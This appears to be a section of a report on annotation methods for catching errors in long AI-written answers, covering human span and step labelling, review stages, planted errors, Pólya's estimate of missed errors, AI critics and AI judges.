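Requesters can split a long response into pieces and still show each annotator the full text. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users who state something false, used this method. Ten annotators, two for each of five languages, looked for phrases that contradicted or endorsed the user's statement. They labelled one line at a time, with the rest of the response greyed out but readable. Responses averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained a contradiction. The researchers thought that labelling whole responses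 would take too long and demand too much concentration.

The surrounding text matters because a phrase like "an oversimplification" counts only if it refers to the user's statement, which may not be clear from the line alone.

The annotators agreed well, with a kappa between 0.80 and 0.89 depending on the language. But outside English, they had first seen the lead annotator's labels for a translation of the same line, which would have pushed them towards the same answer. The two English annotators reached 0.82 without that help, after much practice together. Even with single lines, many of the disagreements during training arose because one person overlooked a phrase and later agreed that it counted.

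The researchers didn't have anyone label whole responses for comparison, so the number of misses this method prevents is unknown. They also used an AI model to choose which lines people saw, because most randomly chosen lines would have contained nothing to find. That saves time, but a phrase the model fails to detect is less likely to reach a human annotator.

Another part of the study suggests that people take in little of a long response. When crowd workers read a whole response that said outright that a statement was false, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 47% of the time and German speakers 44%. Some may have seen the correction and not believed it, so these figures don't show how many noticed it.

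When a long answer is split into passages, contradictions between distant passages go unnoticed unless someone compares them. A 2,000-word answer cut into 20 passages has 190 possible pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2). An annotator assigned one passage could compare it with the 19 greyed-out ones, but has little reason to when the task is to judge that passage. Splitting also hides omissions, since the missing content isn't in any passage that an annotator is asked to judge. A requester can give one more person the whole answer and ask only about contradictions and omissions.

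A person who reads the whole text to look for inconsistencies may not find many. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared the errors that different people had marked in the same translations, most of them long. It measured overlap with an F1 score, which is roughly twice the number of matching marks divided by all the marks both people made. For inconsistencies, F1 was only 0.08. Seeing the whole text evidently didn't lead people to mark the same inconsistencies.

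### Feedback on spans, claims and steps

An overall verdict doesn't show which flaws the annotator saw. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to mark irrelevant or repetitive phrases and false or unsupported sentences. The workers judged missing information for the answer as a whole.

The same workers also gave ordinary preference labels. Each method took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, but in that time a worker could compare four answers or mark the flaws in only one. Marking flaws therefore cost about four times as much per answer.

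Workers agreed more often about specific flaws than about which answer was better, although they rarely agreed on exactly where a flaw began and ended. A reward model trained to predict which of two answers was more complete was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for one trained to predict overall preference. Part of that gap may be because completeness is narrower and easier to predict.

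Wu and colleagues then trained a language model with each kind of feedback and had people compare the results on 200 questions. The model trained on marked flaws made fewer factual errors. Its answer was more complete on 39 questions and less complete on 19. People judged its answer better overall on 61 questions and worse on 49, a difference that could easily be chance. The reference answers averaged only about 65 words, so the experiment doesn't show how well people mark flaws in a long report.

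Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label 800,000 individual reasoning steps in 75,000 AI-written solutions to maths problems. The researchers used the labels only up to the first mistake in each solution. This kept the work close to that of judging the whole solution right or wrong, because without an answer key, an annotator making that judgement already has to look for the first mistake. The researchers also favoured solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model, so annotators spent less time on solutions with obvious errors.

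The researchers tested the resulting reward model on 234 recent exam questions, with 100 attempted solutions to each. It selected a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller test where both models were trained on the same solutions. In that test, a large model supplied the labels instead of human annotators.

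Having annotators stop at the first mistake works for a mathematical solution, where later steps usually depend on earlier ones. It would work badly for a research report, where an annotator who stopped at a false date in the second paragraph could miss an unrelated false claim in the ninth.

Later projects have replaced many of the human labellers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a move to automatic labels, then to labels for the actions of AI agents. It notes that developers often can't tell whether a single action was correct, so they have to estimate this from the outcome of the whole task. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step into a separate logical inference and tests it with Z3, an automatic logic checker. Z3 avoids errors caused by boredom or skimming, but it works only on statements that someone can translate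 into formal logic, which excludes most of what a chatbot writes.

Splitting a task into smaller pieces doesn't make judgements more reliable if the question about each piece is vague. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a language model labelled the steps of an AI system that searches for documents and reasons about them. The research team labelled 50 examples themselves and agreed with the model on 84% of the steps. The model's agreement with a stronger model had a kappa of 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a step added "new useful information".

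Marking spans in long texts is unreliable even for people who do it regularly. In the translations that Almaghout and colleagues studied, agreement between two people's marks had an F1 of 0.51, even though marks counted as matching if they shared a single character. F1 was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor ones and 0.10 for deciding that a text had no errors. LongEval found that scores built from many small judgements can be steadier than overall ratings, but steadier scores help less with corrections, where the requester needs the individual marks to be right.

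### A second person who can add errors

Soylent's voters could choose or reject a revision, but they couldn't report an error that every finder had missed. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested a more flexible second stage at Google. Professional translators reviewed translations with errors already marked, and could delete, change or add marks. The original marks were the reviewer's own, another translator's or an AI system's, and the reviewer didn't know which. The table gives the results for two language pairs as percentages of the original marks.

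| What the reviewer did | Own marks | Another translator's | An AI system's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81–83% | 62–67% | 48% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% | 23–28% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% | 25–29% |
| Added | 30–41% | 55–59% | 174–202% |

In every case, reviewers added more marks than they deleted. Even people who reviewed their own work added at least 30%, so they could recognise many of the errors they had originally missed.

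The researchers had no answer key to confirm that the added marks were right, so they compared marks from separate groups of translators as indirect evidence. F1 between the groups, this time counted by character, was 0.31 to 0.35 before review and 0.36 to 0.39 after both sets had been reviewed, a modest gain for a second round of expert work.

Reviewers also accepted false marks. The researchers planted marks that labelled one or two words as major errors, though none of three earlier annotators had faulted those words. On average, reviewers left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in the Chinese–English translations and 24.8% in the English–German translations. A few people caused much of the problem. The median reviewer of German kept 13.5%, while one kept 78.8%. A requester can identify such people by planting a few false marks before relying on their reviews.

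### Planted errors and Pólya's estimate

Planted errors can measure how often annotators miss errors, as well as misplaced trust. The requester inserts known errors, counts how many the annotators find, and uses that share to estimate the detection rate. For translation work, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) recommends a calibration set with known errors to check annotators' competence. It also recommends working in short segments within the context of the document.

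Planted errors give only a rough estimate of a worker's detection rate unless there are many of them. A worker who finds 14 out of 20 has an estimated rate of 70%, but their true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%. The requester also has to remove every planted error before using the text.

Planted errors are hard to make representative. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used two sets of faulty AI-written programs. In one, OpenAI's contractors had inserted the bugs. In the other, the model had made the bugs itself and a contractor had caught them during ordinary work. The inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average. The difference in difficulty is to be expected, since someone had already found the natural bugs. Neither set represents the bugs that everyone missed.

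A different method needs no planted errors. In 1976 the mathematician George Pólya published a way to estimate misses from two people who read the same text independently. If one finds A errors, the other finds B, and C errors appear on both lists, then:

- Estimated total = A × B ÷ C
- Estimated misses = (A − C) × (B − C) ÷ C

Suppose the first reader finds 30 errors and the second finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reader found 18 of the first reader's 30, or 60%. If that reader found 60% of all errors, then 24 is 60% of the total, so the total is 40. Together the readers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 errors, so they missed 4.

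This works only if every error is equally easy to find. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Algorithm*, written by volunteers who correct scanned books, warns that the formula underestimates the number of missed errors when some are harder to find than others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a text has 50 easy errors that each reader finds 90% of the time and 50 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time. On average, two readers find 50 errors each, 41 of them the same. The formula estimates that about 2 errors remain, when the true number is 41. The estimate is too low because the large overlap makes both readers look thorough, even though nearly all the errors they share are easy ones.

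Two readers who discuss the text will also find more of the same errors, which makes the estimate too low. False alarms usually make it too high. If each reader in the first example also marks 3 correct words as errors, and none of these words are the same, the estimated total rises from 40 to 49.5. A requester should remove false alarms first, then treat the result as a probable minimum. Planting a few errors of the hardest kind would help show how far the true total might exceed that minimum.

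Distributed Proofreaders also found that people catch a smaller share of the errors on pages that have fewer of them. The volunteers suggest that the errors on cleaner pages may be harder to catch, or that proofreaders may get bored when there is little to correct. If boredom is the reason, planting errors would improve attention as well as measure it, but the source reports no test of this.

Repeating the work until nobody changes anything is not a reliable alternative. When volunteers proofread one book ten times, the share of words they altered fell from 1.3% in the second round to 0.11% in the fourth, then rose to 0.76% in the eighth. Many of the later changes involved hyphens, dashes and ellipses. The tenth round altered 0.37% of the words but corrected no OCR errors.

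### What AI criticism adds

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write criticisms of AI-written code. Each criticism quotes a passage and describes what is wrong with it. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into the code than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge.

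The model also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than people did. Contractors who started from its criticism wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews contained fewer false alarms than the model's but more than those of unaided contractors. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. Longer criticisms identified more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and the researchers don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

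CriticGPT also reviewed answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and 24% of the time agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without criticism, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers where the model had reported a problem. If the model had reported problems in half of the answers, the 24% would amount to 12% of all answers. Some contractors may also have accepted reported problems that weren't real. The programs in the study were short, and the researchers didn't investigate bugs spread over many lines, which are the closest equivalent in code to a contradiction between distant paragraphs.

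In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave professional translators AI-generated error marks to edit. Segments ended up with 1.6 marks on average, compared with 0.5 when people worked alone, and the time per segment fell from 58 to 52 seconds. Most of the increase in marks came from the AI system, which had supplied 1.5 per segment. By contrast, Riley and colleagues' translators had found 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems before seeing any AI marks, and starting from those marks saved them only 2% to 12% of their time.

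To test whether people relied too heavily on AI error marks, Zouhar and colleagues damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. The damage was crude, such as ending a sentence about a postponed meeting with "squirrels are never". People who had AI marks elsewhere in the text marked the damaged words 71% of the time, compared with 56% for people without AI help. But people with help gave the damaged version a lower overall score than the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for people without help. AI marks therefore didn't stop people from looking for other errors, but may have made their overall scores less sensitive to them.

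Zouhar and colleagues also estimate that skipping segments where the AI found no errors would save up to 24% of the budget with almost no effect on the ranking of translation systems. Skipping these segments is reasonable for ranking systems but riskier for producing corrections or training data, because no person would see the errors the AI missed.

AI help seems most useful for questions that facts can settle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared preference labels made in several ways with a set of human-verified labels.

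| Who made the labels | Agreement on objective items | Agreement on subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
| AI guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| AI guided by people, with similar examples to consult | 93% | 84% |

People guiding an AI model outperformed people working alone by six points on objective items but only one point on subjective ones. The verified labels came from the same project, so they may favour its methods.

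Some crowd workers use AI without telling the requester. Zouhar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which up to 46% of annotators used language models on a summarising task. The share is probably lower for tasks that need only a few clicks, where a chatbot saves less time. *Pushback in a Haystack* asked its Chinese-speaking participants to write out a line of a Tang dynasty poem by hand, and only one submission looked AI-generated. A handwriting task is a good way to exclude bots, but it doesn't stop a person from copying later answers from a chatbot.

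Hidden AI use also undermines the other safeguards. If two workers give the same text to the same chatbot, they will tend to miss the same errors. Their agreement will be high and Pólya's estimate of missed errors will be low, even though the text has in effect had only one reader. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that offering AI help openly could reduce undisclosed use. It would also let the requester record which marks came from the AI.

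### AI judges and long answers

Replacing the annotator with an AI judge doesn't remove the effect of length. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Long-form RewardBench*, using answers of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of an answer and similar but acceptable statements at the same places in another, then checked whether a judge preferred the better copy. They inserted about one error per 1,000 tokens, so longer answers had more errors.

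GPT-4o, which writes out its verdict, generally became less accurate as answers got longer, even though longer answers contained more errors to notice. It was also less accurate on errors in the middle of an answer than on errors near either end. The accuracy of a reward model that outputs only a score varied less with length, but the model did better on errors near the end. The researchers tested only these two judges, using planted errors, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer judges may behave differently. Requesters can repeat the test on the judge they use.

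AI judges can also have trouble locating errors. Almaghout and colleagues asked four models for the position of each error and the faulty text. At least 80% of the positions didn't match the quoted text, so the researchers had to search for the quotation instead. Agreement on minor errors was also much lower between models and people (F1 of 0.12 to 0.17) than among people (0.33). Findeis and colleagues found that access to evidence helps with factual errors.

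### Spending one hour on a 2,000-word answer

Suppose a developer has 60 minutes of annotator time to find the flaws in a 2,000-word answer. Three designs are possible:

- **Single reader:** one person checks the whole answer for 60 minutes.
- **Quarters:** four people each check 500 words for 15 minutes, with the rest greyed out.
- **Reader and reviewer:** one person works on the whole answer for 40 minutes, then another reads it and rechecks the marks in 20 minutes.

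The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- The answer makes 100 factual claims, of which 8 are false, and has 2 contradictions between distant passages.
- Reading takes 0.4 seconds a word, the typical speed at Distributed Proofreaders, or about 13 minutes for the whole answer.
- Checking a claim takes 40 seconds with the source supplied, about the same as in LongEval.
- Annotators catch 90% of the false claims they check and 10% of those they only read. They wrongly reject 5% of the sound claims they check.
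- Someone who reads the whole answer has a 50% chance of noticing each contradiction. Someone with a quarter notices none, and needs 2 extra minutes to learn what the rest is about.
- The reviewer removes four in five false alarms and keeps all the correct marks.

| Design | Claims checked | False claims found | Contradictions found | Total flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reader | 70 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
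| Quarters | 58 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Reader and reviewer | 40 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.4 |

The single reader finds the most flaws because only 13 of the 60 minutes are spent reading. The reviewer has to read the answer again, but leaves far fewer false alarms. If a false alarm does as much harm as a missed flaw, the reader and reviewer do best, with 4.9 more flaws found than false alarms, compared with 3.1 for the single reader and 1.8 for the quarters. The reader and reviewer would be the better choice for corrections that go straight into training data, but the single reader is better if an editor will check every mark anyway.

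Splitting the answer into quarters for four readers does worst here because the example assumes that attention stays constant. The four readers would match the single reader's total if the single reader's chance of catching a checked false claim averaged about 58% over the hour instead of 90%, or 76% if all ten flaws were false claims. If attention declines less than this, a cheaper remedy is to give one person the four quarters in turn, with short breaks between them. That person learns what the answer is about only once and can still notice contradictions.

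AI criticism could help the single reader find more flaws by suggesting which claims to check first. If 90% of the false claims were among the 70 the reader checked, instead of the 70% expected by chance, the reader would find 7.6 flaws instead of 6.3. The gain would be smaller if the reader accepted the AI's mistakes or became less careful with claims the AI hadn't criticised.

Supplying the sources matters more than the choice of design. The DeepFact experts had to find the evidence themselves, and at their pace an hour would cover about three of the 100 claims under any of the designs. In that case, the developer would do better to pay to collect sources before dividing up the reading.
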